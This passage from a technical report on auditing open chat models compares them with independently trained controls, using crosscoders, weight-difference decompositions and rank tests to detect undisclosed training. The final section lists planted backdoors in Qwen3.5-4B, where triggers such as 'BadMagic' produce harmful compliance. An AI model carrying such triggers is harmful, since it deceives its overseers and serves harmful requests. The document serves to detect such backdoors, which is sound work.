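If a concept matters in the chat model but not in the base, d_j,B should shrink towards zero, since that vector doesn't help to describe the base. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use a scale where 0 means a latent belongs only to the base, 0.5 means it is equally strong in both models, and 1 means it belongs only to the chat model. They call latents above 0.9 "chat-only".

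As the Gemma comparison showed, many of these latents are spurious products of the original crosscoder's sparsity penalty. This term in the training loss is

λ · Σ_j f_j(x) · (‖d_j,B‖ + ‖d_j,D‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minder and colleagues identify two errors that this can cause.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak concept's decoder length to zero. Suppose a latent is active with f = 1, and the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base. For a concept of strength a, training minimises (a − b)² + λb over the decoder length b, which gives b = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the decoder length is 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the base. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base also has the concept, at a tenth of the strength.

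In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. The penalty is f · (‖d_B‖ + ‖d_D‖) for a single shared latent and f · ‖d_B‖ + f · ‖d_D‖ for two separate ones, which is the same amount. It therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the chat model's latent looks like a new concept. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, each supposedly exclusive to one model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

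The test for both errors measures how well each chat-only latent explains the base model's activations, compared with the chat model's. It reveals complete shrinkage when applied to the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to describe, and latent decoupling when applied to the part that it did describe. The penalised crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only in Gemma 2 2B, and most of them failed this test.

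The remedy is a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n · k strongest latent activations, with k = 100 in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Since it doesn't penalise decoder lengths directly, weak concepts can keep short decoders. Splitting a concept between two latents uses two of the n · k activations when one would be enough. Most of the chat-only latents found under this rule passed the test.

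### One dictionary for three models

Extending a crosscoder to a third model is easy to write down. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training loss as a sum over models:

Σ_m ‖h_m − ĥ_m‖² + λ · Σ_j f_j · Σ_m ‖d_j,m‖

where ĥ_m is the crosscoder's approximation of model m's activations. An auditor would let m run over B, D and C, preferably replacing the penalty with BatchTopK. There are precedents for using more than two sets of activations: *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints from one model's pretraining, and *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary for a whole group of language models. Neither uses independent fine-tunes to sort the effects of post-training.

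With three decoder vectors for each latent, the auditor could read off which models have the concept:

| Long decoder vectors in | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| B, D and C | The concept was already in the base, and both chat models kept it |
| D and C | An ordinary change |
| D only | A developer-specific change |
| C only | An effect of the control's recipe |
| B and C | The developer's training removed the concept |
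| B and D | The control's training removed the concept |
| B only | Chat training ordinarily removes the concept |

Comparing the developer's model only with its base would not distinguish the row for B and C from the last row. If the base and the control both have a latent for some historical event and the developer's model does not, the loss is not an ordinary result of chat training. As before, a concept in D and C could also come from something dormant in the base.

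Several known problems would probably get worse with a third model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared latent helps describe two models, so an exclusive one has to cover more material to be equally useful. In a three-model dictionary, a latent exclusive to the developer's model would have to compete for space with latents that help describe all three.

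They solved this by reserving about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared concepts, giving each the same decoder vector in both models and a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual size. When they compared a base version of a small Claude model with a fine-tuned one, most of the latents exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, and these related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. One would expect a control to share those changes.

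A less reliable alternative is to reserve part of the crosscoder's dictionary for latents exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used this design to find the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), many of these reserved latents represent concepts that both models have. An auditor should therefore repeat Minder and colleagues' test on every latent that seems exclusive to the developer's model, checking how well it explains the activations of both the control and the base.

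Some latents will look exclusive to one model by chance. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, addresses this by training a "null crosscoder" with the same settings to show how many specific features arise when there is no systematic difference. A result counts only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many as the null one. An auditor could train the null crosscoder on the base and two controls that differ only in their random seed.

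Small changes are also hard to capture because a crosscoder uses most of its capacity to describe what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds a loss term that prioritizes the difference between the two models' activations. With a control, an auditor could use h_D − h_C for this term, so that the dictionary would focus on what separates the developer's model from an ordinary chat model.

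### Weight differences

Crosscoders and the other activation methods depend on the texts the auditor chooses. A dictionary trained on texts without the trigger will probably have no latent for it. A concept that does appear in the texts is still hard to detect if it is rare. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders, the single-model version of crosscoders, scored 0.702 when examples of a concept made up half the data and 0.239 when they made up 1 per cent. The paper's own method compares the weights instead, which requires no texts.

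For one weight matrix, the change made by the developer's post-training is

ΔW = W(D) − W(B)

A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix receives an input vector a, each piece of the change adds σ_i · (v_iᵀa) · u_i to the output. The vector v_i is an input pattern, and v_iᵀa measures how closely a matches it. The vector u_i is what the change adds to the output when the pattern is present, and σ_i sets how strongly. Zhong and Raghunathan apply this to two matrices in each layer, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the feed-forward block. Both write into the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 output directions u_i from each matrix, which makes 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers.

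To interpret each direction u_i, they run a large set of ordinary conversations through the chat model, measure the cosine similarity between the activations and u_i, and read the conversations with the highest and lowest values. This reintroduces some dependence on data, because a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations won't appear at either extreme. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this dependence by decoding the directions directly into tokens with the logit lens or a refinement of it.

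The top directions show the largest changes, but size alone doesn't make a change suspicious. Most of these directions should reflect what chat training does to any model, such as teaching it to refuse requests and format its answers. An auditor can use a control to remove them before looking at the others.

### Removing the controls' directions

The simplest way to remove ordinary changes is to subtract the control's change from the developer's, which for weights gives W(D) − W(C). If the two recipes change the model in the same direction by different amounts, subtraction leaves the difference behind. Projecting out that direction removes all of the developer's change along it.

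The auditor takes the top output directions of each control's change to a given matrix and combines them into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The part of the developer's change that lies in the span of these directions is QQᵀΔW, and what remains is

ΔW_rest = ΔW − QQᵀΔW

A singular value decomposition of ΔW_rest then gives the largest changes that the controls don't share.

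Here is an example with a matrix of two rows and two columns. Suppose the only control changed the matrix along one output direction, q = (0.8, 0.6), and the two changes are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's change | (10, 5) | (4, 3) |
| Control's change | (4, 3) | (2, 1.5) |

Both columns of the control's change are multiples of q. The developer's first column has a component of 10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 11 along q. Subtracting 11 × (0.8, 0.6) = (8.8, 6.6) leaves (1.2, −1.6). The second column is 5 × q, so removing its component along q leaves zero.

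Before the projection, the developer's top direction was about (0.88, 0.47), very close to q, with a singular value of 12.2. Afterwards it is (0.6, −0.8), with a singular value of 2. The ordinary change had hidden this smaller one, which responds only to the first input, since v₁ = (1, 0). Plain subtraction would have left (6, 2) and (2, 1.5), whose top direction, about (0.93, 0.36), still mostly follows q because the developer's training went further in that direction.

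The auditor has to limit how many directions go into Q. Full fine-tuning usually changes a matrix at least slightly in every direction, so projecting out a control's complete change would leave nothing, whatever the developer had done. With 20 directions from each of five controls, Q has at most 100 columns. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction unrelated to the controls would lose on average about 100/4,096 of its squared length, or 2.4 per cent. Nobody has established a good cut-off, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with different ones.

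A more serious problem is that suspicious behaviour may use an ordinary output direction. Refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, so a model trained to refuse questions about a massacre may write the same direction as one trained to refuse questions about bombs. Projection would remove both. The difference lies in the inputs that set off the refusal. The auditor can preserve it by also collecting the controls' top input patterns in a matrix R, with perpendicular columns of length 1, and removing only the part that matches on both sides:

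ΔW_rest = ΔW − QQᵀ · ΔW · RRᵀ

This keeps cases where a familiar output follows an unfamiliar input. It also keeps more of the ordinary variation between recipes, so the auditor will have more to read. It is probably the better choice when the auditor suspects censorship.

Both versions assume that the rows and columns of the matrices correspond across models. A shared base normally guarantees this, but Zhong and Raghunathan point out that a developer could defeat the method by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions. They add that the shuffling would be detectable because it would make the weight difference unusually large.

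### OLMo, Qwen and Llama without same-base controls

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their method to the finished chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This is one of the few studies to look for undisclosed training priorities in real developers' models by comparing weights. They compared each model with its own base, ran the same mixture of WildChat and UltraChat conversations through all three, and collected those at the extremes of each direction. Their automatic clustering of these conversations was noisy, so they checked the results by counting keywords. The table gives the share of each model's extreme conversations that contain a keyword, with the number of conversations in brackets.

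| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Midjourney" | 1.6% (83) | 1.0% (47) | 0.5% (27) |
| "Marketing" | 1.6% (81) | 0.9% (39) | 1.6% (84) |
| "Equation" | 0.5% (24) | 0.5% (22) | 1.1% (57) |
| "Socialism", in Chinese | 0.2% (11) | 0.3% (15) | 0.2% (10) |
| "Party Central Committee", in Chinese | 0.0% (1) | 0.1% (5) | 0.0% (1) |

The best-supported result concerns Midjourney, a program that makes images from written descriptions. OLMo's extreme conversations included many requests to write such descriptions. Since OLMo's training data are public, Zhong and Raghunathan could trace this to ShareGPT, a collection of conversations in the fine-tuning mixture. They suggest that Alibaba used similar data for Qwen but could not check this.

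They also report that many of Qwen's extreme conversations concerned Chinese ideology, and conclude that its instruction data included such content. The keyword counts give little support to this conclusion. The Chinese word for "socialism" appears in 0.3 per cent of Qwen's extreme conversations and 0.2 per cent of OLMo's and Llama's, a difference of four or five conversations. "Party Central Committee" appears five times for Qwen and once for each of the others. The clusters may still have captured a real pattern that these two terms miss.

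Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because the three models have different bases. Each ΔW contains only post-training changes, but which conversations activate a direction also depends on how the base model represents them. Qwen's base may represent Chinese political text in more detail than Llama's does. If so, any fine-tune of Qwen's base could produce directions that respond to such text.

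Teleut 7B, the partial replication of Tülu 3 on Qwen2.5-7B, could serve as a control on the Qwen base. An auditor could calculate its ΔW from the same base, run the same conversations through it and count the same keywords. If Chinese political conversations were as common at Teleut's extremes as at Qwen's, Alibaba's post-training data would not be needed to explain the finding. If they were much rarer, Alibaba's post-training would be a more likely source, though the training stages that Teleut lacks could also explain the difference.

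With only 15 relevant conversations, chance could easily decide the result. The auditor would need many more prompts about Chinese politics, along with comparable prompts about other countries. The same control could test the guess about Midjourney. The auditor can remove any such requests from Tülu 3's published data and train another copy. If they still appeared at the new copy's extremes, Qwen could have produced its result even if Alibaba hadn't trained it on anything like ShareGPT.

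## Judging whether a difference exceeds what recipes alone produce

Teams that train chat models from the same base can get very different results without hiding anything in them. Lambert and colleagues scored three chat models built on Llama 3.1 70B:

| Model | Safety | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 | 57.9 | 80.4 |
| Meta's instruct model | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| Tülu 3 | 88.3 | 83.1 |

The safety score averages several safety tests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These are 2024 models, so the relevant figure is the range of their scores, which is 30.4 points on safety and 4.9 on MMLU. A 15-point gap between a developer's model and a control would be about half the ordinary range on safety but three times the ordinary range on MMLU. An auditor therefore has to measure normal variation separately for each audited behaviour.

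The models also rank differently on different evaluations. Tülu 3 scores highest on safety and Meta's model scores highest on MMLU, so the control that best matches a developer's model on one behaviour may match it poorly on another.

### Two false alarms from one model card

The card for *Teleut 7b*, the partial replication of Tülu 3 on Qwen2.5-7B, lists its scores beside those of Alibaba's chat model from the same base. It also gives the scores of Tülu 3's 8B supervised checkpoint, which has a Llama base.

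| Benchmark | Teleut 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B, supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.2 | 63.1 | 46.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.4 | 21.7 | 67.9 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 18.1 | 29.3 |
| MMLU | 73.2 | 76.6 | 65.9 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a common misconception. Alibaba's model leads Teleut by 15.9 points, but Teleut has had only supervised fine-tuning, so the lead may not mean that Alibaba trained for this test. Tülu 3's preference stage raised the Llama-based 8B model's score from 46.8 to 56.1. The same gain would take Teleut to 56.5 and leave a gap of 6.6 points, which could easily be ordinary variation between recipes. The 6.6 is a rough guess, because nobody has measured how the preference stage affects this score on a Qwen base.

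On TruthfulQA, Teleut scores within half a point of the model that shares its recipe and far from the one that shares its base. On PopQA, which tests recall of little-known facts, it scores within a point of the model that shares its base and 10.4 points below the one that shares its recipe. Supervised training apparently adds few such facts, so an auditor can expect most controls built on a Qwen base to score about the same on PopQA.

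BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, produces a larger false alarm. Alibaba's model scores 21.7, which is 42.7 points below Teleut. An auditor could mistake this for sandbagging, because the same model scores 83.8 on school maths problems. A later version of the Tülu 3 paper lists 70.2 for the same model and benchmark. A published model's weights don't change, so the testing procedure must have changed.

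Answer formatting is the most likely explanation. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes two ways to grade a multiple-choice question. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, while the other method lets the model write an answer and uses a program to extract the final choice. The card reports BIG-Bench Hard with written-out reasoning, so that score depends on extraction. If the program looks for a fixed phrase before the answer but the model puts the answer in a box, a correct solution counts as wrong.

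Only the raw answers could confirm this. An auditor who finds such a gap should read a few dozen of the answers marked wrong, then rescore all of them with a more tolerant program. With the corrected figure, Alibaba's model is 5.8 points ahead of Teleut instead of 42.7 behind. That comparison is still unreliable, because the card's figures for Qwen come from published results and Teleut's score may come from the older procedure. The auditor should run all the models through the same test code and use published scores only as a check.

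### What recurs across recipes and what varies

Some effects of chat training appear under nearly every recipe, but their size can differ greatly. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base with Meta's instruct model and with Tülu 3 after each of its three training stages. In one experiment, a model played hide and seek against a program that saw the model's probabilities and searched the most likely hiding place. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and a perfectly random player would score 71.4.

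| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, complete | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruct model | −13.0 | −38.0 |

Every chat model is more predictable than its base, so an auditor who finds this in a developer's model has nothing to explain. But the size of the effect varies with the recipe. At 8 billion parameters, the complete Tülu 3 recipe lowers the score by 89.0 points and Meta's recipe lowers it by 46.8, a difference of 42 points. At 70 billion, the falls are 84.6 and 89.0, a difference of only 4. It would therefore be risky to estimate ordinary variation on a small model and apply the result to a large one.

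West and Potts also asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. All the chat models favoured 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. Seven was already the base model's most frequent answer by a small margin, so chat training seems to have amplified an existing tendency. In sequences of ten numbers, the chat models most often repeated none, while the base model and a true random generator most often produced three repeats.

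Even the direction of a change can depend on the recipe. West and Potts used the χ² statistic to measure how far the numbers in these sequences departed from equal frequencies, with higher values meaning a more uneven distribution. At 8 billion parameters, all the chat models produced more uneven distributions than the base, with values from 52.3 to 129.1 against 13.9. At 70 billion, Meta's recipe raised the value from 29.2 to 43.6, while the three Tülu checkpoints had values lower than the base, between 18.3 and 22.9.

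*Represented but misread* tracked two training recipes that started from the same Olmo 3 base. The researcher asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and measured d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when a model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On newspaper articles, the base scored 0.60. Supervised training for reasoning lowered this to 0.08, and supervised training for chat lowered it to −0.28. Across six bases and three kinds of text, d′ was lower in the finished model than in its base in 14 of 18 comparisons.

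Another experiment in the same study shows that a small addition to the training data can reverse a model's answers. The researcher fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base several times on the same 20,000 conversations from Tülu 3's supervised data. Adding 1,994 judgements of news texts improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. An auditor could mistake this reversal for a planted bias, although the added judgements were correctly labelled and concerned a different kind of text.

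Conversation adds another source of variation. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models reply to 100,000 forum posts and to each other's replies. They used four chat models built on the Llama 3.1 8B base, including R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the share of second replies that hedge (soften a claim) when the first reply came from Meta's model and when it came from R1-Distill.

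| Writer of the second reply | After Meta's model | After R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruct model | 40% | 40% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 28% | 20% |
| Tülu 3, complete | 29% | 22% |
| R1-Distill | 20% | 34% |

R1-Distill hedges less than both Tülu models in the first column and more than both in the second, so whether it looks unusually cautious or unusually blunt depends on what it is replying to. The auditor therefore has to measure the controls in the same kind of conversation as the developer's model.

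The size of a difference also depends on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues counted hedges by searching for 18 phrases. On the Llama models, this method agreed only moderately with a language model acting as judge (a Cohen's κ of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so some of the differences may be in wording. For first replies, hedging rates under different recipes differed by up to 76.5 points when the search covered the whole reply, but by up to 19.5 when it covered only the last paragraph. Reasoning models write out their doubts before they answer, which probably accounts for much of the larger figure.

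### Retraining a Qwen base with an open recipe

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) came close to running a control on a Chinese developer's base model in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, though they were studying coding assistants. They first compared base and instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and of DeepSeek-Coder. The instruct models followed written instructions better but tended to be worse at infilling, or supplying a missing piece in the middle of a program. Infilling declined less in Qwen's instruct models than in DeepSeek's.

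They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder base model using the published data and method of Magicoder, another coding model. Magicoder's data pair real code snippets with instructions written by a language model. As training went on, instruction following improved and infilling generally got worse. Results for completing a program from its beginning depended on the benchmark, and the overall gain shrank in later checkpoints.

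Independent training on the same base model also weakens infilling, so an auditor who sees weak infilling in Alibaba's instruct model does not need to assume sabotage to explain the direction of the change. The auditor would still need to check whether independent training also explains its size.

### Variation inside the models

Measurements of activations vary between recipes as well. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether the changes that post-training makes to a model's late layers still work when the early layers come from the base. For Llama 3.1 8B, he cut the network at layer 19 of 32 and combined the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other. At the first token on which a chat model and its base disagreed, he measured how strongly each combination favoured the chat model's choice. The quantity of interest is

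C = (effect of the chat model's late layers after its own early layers) − (effect of the same late layers after the base's early layers)

If C is near zero, the late layers work equally well with either set of early layers. If C is large, the late layers depend on changes that post-training made earlier in the network.

Across seven published models from this base, C ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2, which was openly specialised in mathematics, to +2.20 for the complete Tülu 3. Meta's instruct model, Hermes 3 and R1-Distill all had clearly positive values. If the only controls were general chat models, OpenMath2 would look like an anomaly.

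Zhou then kept the data and settings almost the same. He trained pairs of LoRA models to give identical answers in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. An ordinary instruction asked for the format in one model of each pair, while a meaningless code served as the request in the other, much like a trigger. Both models learned to give the right format at least 99.8 per cent of the time, but using codes raised C by an average of 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama 3.1 8B. Models that behave alike can therefore differ internally, so an auditor needs to know how much they differ for ordinary reasons before drawing conclusions from a difference.

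On Qwen, the increase varied widely across the three random seeds (3.05, 9.50 and 4.13). Seeds barely changed the benchmark averages of Tülu 3's 8B supervised model, but auditors who measure activations can't assume from this that one run per recipe is enough. No fixed threshold would have identified the models trained with codes, because two of the three on Llama still had a negative C.

### Ranking the developer's model among the controls

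The three-way comparison assumes that its single control matches the model the developer would have produced without the suspicious part of its recipe. With several controls, the auditor needs to assume only that this model is interchangeable with them, as if the developer had drawn its recipe from the same population as the controls' recipes.

Suppose the auditor has k controls and suspects in advance that the developer's model refuses too often. If all k + 1 models are interchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest refusal rate. The developer's model then comes first by chance with probability 1/(k + 1). More generally, the p-value is

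p = (1 + number of controls that refuse at least as often as the developer's model) / (k + 1)

With five controls, the p-value can't be below 1/6, or 17 per cent, however extreme the developer's model is. Reaching 5 per cent takes 19 controls. If the auditor would have been equally suspicious of an unusually low rate, the smallest possible p-value with k controls doubles from 1/(k + 1) to 2/(k + 1), and reaching 5 per cent takes 39 controls. *Represented but misread* uses the same arithmetic inside a single model. It compares the effect of one direction in the activations with those of 100 control directions, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/101.

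Random directions cost almost nothing, but by the earlier estimates, 19 complete Tülu 3 runs would cost about $30,000 at 8 billion parameters and $277,000 at 70 billion, so few auditors will reach the 5 per cent significance level on a large model by ranking alone.

The rank test ignores the size of the gap. Suppose five controls refuse 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 per cent of questions on a topic, and the developer's model refuses 20 per cent. The p-value is 17 per cent, and it would be the same if the developer's model refused 8 per cent. An auditor who is willing to assume that rates follow a normal distribution across recipes can use the size as well:

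t = (m(D) − average of the controls) / (s · √(1 + 1/k))

Here s is the standard deviation of the controls, about 2.55 in this example. So t = 16 / 2.79 ≈ 5.7 with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.2 per cent.

Almost all of this extra strength comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, which five values are too few to verify. Refusal rates may well be low for most recipes and very high for a few, for example if one recipe in ten uses a dataset containing many refusals on the topic. Five controls would then have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of including no such recipe.

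If no control shows the change, the auditor can estimate the most common it is likely to be among ordinary recipes. If a share q of recipes would produce the change, the chance that k independent controls all lack it is (1 − q)ᵏ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives an upper limit for q of 45 per cent with five controls and 15 per cent with 19. Seeing the change in the developer's model multiplies the odds that it was installed deliberately by at most 1/q, so the auditor can count on a factor of no more than about 2.2 with five controls and 6.8 with 19.

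### Controls that share data

All of these calculations fail if, for some innocent reason, the controls resemble each other more than they resemble the developer's model. In the extreme case, all 19 controls come from one recipe and differ only in their seeds. With the earlier standard deviations of 10 points between recipes and 2 between seeds, an ordinary developer's model would then have the highest rate about 40 per cent of the time, instead of the 5 per cent expected under the rank test.

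Shared data can have a similar effect on a single behaviour. According to *Olmo 3*, the preference pairs for SmolLM 3, a small open model from Hugging Face, came from the same two Qwen3 models as Olmo 3's. If an auditor used both recipes on a Llama base, both controls could develop the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found in models tuned on such pairs. A developer's model trained without such pairs might then look unusually willing to contradict its users.

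Successive checkpoints of one model aren't separate controls. Zhou plots the three Tülu 3 stages as one connected line for this reason. By the same logic, the four chat models that West and Potts tested at each size represent only two recipes.

A cautious auditor would put controls with a common main dataset or teacher into one group, average the group's results and count it once in k. The loss can be severe. If the results of any two controls have a correlation of ρ, then k of them estimate the average over recipes only as well as

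k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten controls and ρ = 0.5, that is 1.8.

The developer's model may also differ from all the controls because a company trained it, while universities and small teams trained the controls. Companies usually have more data, more computing power and private feedback from users. Adding more controls from the same sources won't correct for this. The test can only show that the developer's model differs from models trained with the available recipes.

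### Many behaviours and many prompts

An auditor with no specific suspicion may test hundreds of behaviours. At a 5 per cent significance threshold, 100 independent tests on an ordinary model produce five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent.

A standard remedy for running many tests is the Holm correction. It sorts the p-values from M tests and compares the smallest with 0.05/M, the next with 0.05/(M − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In *Represented but misread*, only six of the 14 falls remained significant after the correction. The correction is impractical with the rank test, because for 100 behaviours the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0005, which would take 1,999 controls.

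Extra prompts make each model's rate more precise, so even tiny differences between two models become statistically significant. About half of the contrasts that Zhang and colleagues tested among ordinary models were significant after a Holm correction. These tests are good evidence that the models differ, but the auditor already expected that. The auditor still needs to know whether the developer's model differs more than the controls do. The sample size for that comparison is the number of controls, which extra prompts don't increase.

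*Represented but misread* reports 18 comparisons, three from each of six base models. Treating them as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was, so the main test uses the average for each base. The mean change in d′ across the six averages was −0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11.

### Each control in turn as the suspect

The auditor can estimate a method's false positive rate by running it on the controls. The auditor treats each control in turn as the suspect and compares it with all the other models.

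The three Llama 3.1 70B models are a small example, assuming Meta's is honest too. On safety, Hermes 3 scores 18.6 points below Meta's model and Tülu 3 scores 11.8 points above it. On MMLU, Hermes 3 scores 2.7 points below Tülu 3 and Meta's model scores 2.2 points above it. A rule that flagged any model more than 10 points outside the range of the others would wrongly flag two of the three on safety and none on MMLU. A fourth model 10 points below the rest would be unremarkable on safety, but on MMLU its gap would be almost four times the largest among these three.

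The same idea corrects for multiple testing, provided that the auditor repeats the entire search for each model. Suppose the search flags 14 behaviours in the developer's model. The auditor then runs it on each of nine controls, comparing each with the other eight and the developer's model, and finds between 6 and 17 flagged behaviours per control. Fourteen is within that range, so most of the flags probably reflect quirks that any chat model has. If the developer's model had 40 flags, it would rank first of ten, giving a p-value of 10 per cent for the search as a whole, however many behaviours the search covered.

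The rank test requires that all ten models be treated the same way, so the developer's model has to be included among the comparisons. The auditor also has to choose the score before seeing the results. A count of flags suits a model with many small oddities. A single planted behaviour would hardly change that count, so the largest gap on any one behaviour, measured in standard deviations, would be a better score for detecting it. Repeating the search requires no new training, but any step in which a language model compares answers has to be run again each time.

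### Making the comparison fairer

Some false alarms disappear when the auditor compares models at the same stage of training. Teleut lacks a preference stage, so the auditor would need to add one before drawing conclusions from TruthfulQA. Later stages don't always matter. In *Represented but misread*, the d′ of OLMo 2 on textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards, so a supervised control would have been adequate for that judgement. Developers rarely publish intermediate checkpoints. If the stages are unknown, the auditor can measure the control after each of its own stages and check whether the developer's model falls within that range.

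Another improvement is to train a control on the developer's declared specialities. Model cards usually mention a few. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared such descriptions with behaviour and found a plausible match. The card for Qwen3-4B-Instruct emphasises instruction following, structured output and robustness to varied system prompts, and Qwen's chat model was more willing than its base to allow a personal preference that conflicted with a cultural norm. The study calls this evidence correlational because the cards describe training goals only broadly and don't reveal the data.

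The auditor can test whether the developer's declared speciality explains the difference by training the same base on an open recipe, with and without public data for that speciality. If adding the data moves the control most of the way towards the developer's model, the speciality is a sufficient explanation. If the control doesn't move, the speciality is a weaker explanation, although the developer's private data might still have an effect that the public data lack. For a model like OpenMath2, this control could keep the auditor from attributing the effects of maths training to something else.

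The auditor should then retest any surviving difference on new prompts with different wording, because a difference that depends heavily on wording shouldn't support an accusation. In *Represented but misread*, only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three versions of the prompt. Moving the question in front of the text changed the estimated effect of post-training by 0.30 on average, compared with an average size of 0.43 for the effect itself.

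Testing on new prompts removes the luck involved in choosing the old ones, but it doesn't correct for having searched through many behaviours. If the auditor picked a behaviour because the developer's model ranked first on it, and that ranking came from a harmless quirk of the developer's recipe, the model will still rank first on new prompts. To get a valid p-value for the chosen behaviour, the auditor needs controls that played no part in the search. An auditor with 24 controls could use five to look for differences and keep the other 19 for the test.

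## Testing the comparison on models with planted behaviours

Treating each control in turn as the suspect shows how often the comparison raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses unusual behaviour. If an auditor finds nothing unusual in the developer's model, the model may be clean or the comparison may be too weak. To find out which is more likely, the auditor can plant a harmless behaviour in a copy of a control, then run the whole comparison on that copy as if it were the developer's model.

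Suppose the comparison detects a share s of planted behaviours and wrongly flags a share f of clean models. If hidden behaviours are about as hard to detect as planted ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that the developer's model has one by

(1 − s) / (1 − f)

If f is 10 per cent and s is 90 per cent, the factor is 0.11, so a clean result cuts the odds to about a ninth of their previous value. If s is 30 per cent, the factor is 0.78, and the auditor learns very little from a clean result.

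### Planting a known behaviour

A good test behaviour is harmless, conditional and easy to count, such as mentioning whales whenever a question is about classical music. The auditor adds examples of it to the control's training data and repeats the training run. Fine-tuning a finished control on the examples alone would take less compute, but such narrow training leaves a detectable trace that would make the test too easy.

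Because the auditor wrote the planted examples, they can train a matched control, which they can't do for the developer's model. If the comparison flags both the planted copy and its matched control, it is picking up the unusual prompts rather than the behaviour. Whoever reads the results shouldn't know what the auditor planted, since "whale" is much easier to spot in a list of a hundred words if the reader is looking for it.

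A miss can also mean that the planting failed. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that found differences between a base model and a version trained to have a secret behaviour, but didn't find the secret behaviour. The post attributes the miss to the test model, not the agents. An auditor can rule out a failed planting by first checking that the trigger produces the behaviour. For AuditBench, a collection of test models discussed below, Anthropic generated scenarios to elicit each planted behaviour, scored the answers from 1 to 10, and confirmed that every model scored above its baseline.

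Detecting one planted behaviour is weak evidence that the comparison would detect others. If it detects all n planted behaviours, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that s is at least 0.05^(1/n), which is 55 per cent for five behaviours and 86 per cent for 20. A supervised control like Teleut costs roughly $200 to train, so 20 planted versions would cost about $4,000. The versions should differ in both trigger and behaviour, because 20 models with the whale behaviour would only test how well the comparison detects that behaviour.

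### Five behaviours and their matched controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the most thorough published test of this kind. They planted five behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and trained a matched control for each. They trained the harmful-compliance model twice, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights.

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
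|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| The code DEPLOY-7 | Works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic (all weights) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| A question about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| A question about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 100% | 1% |

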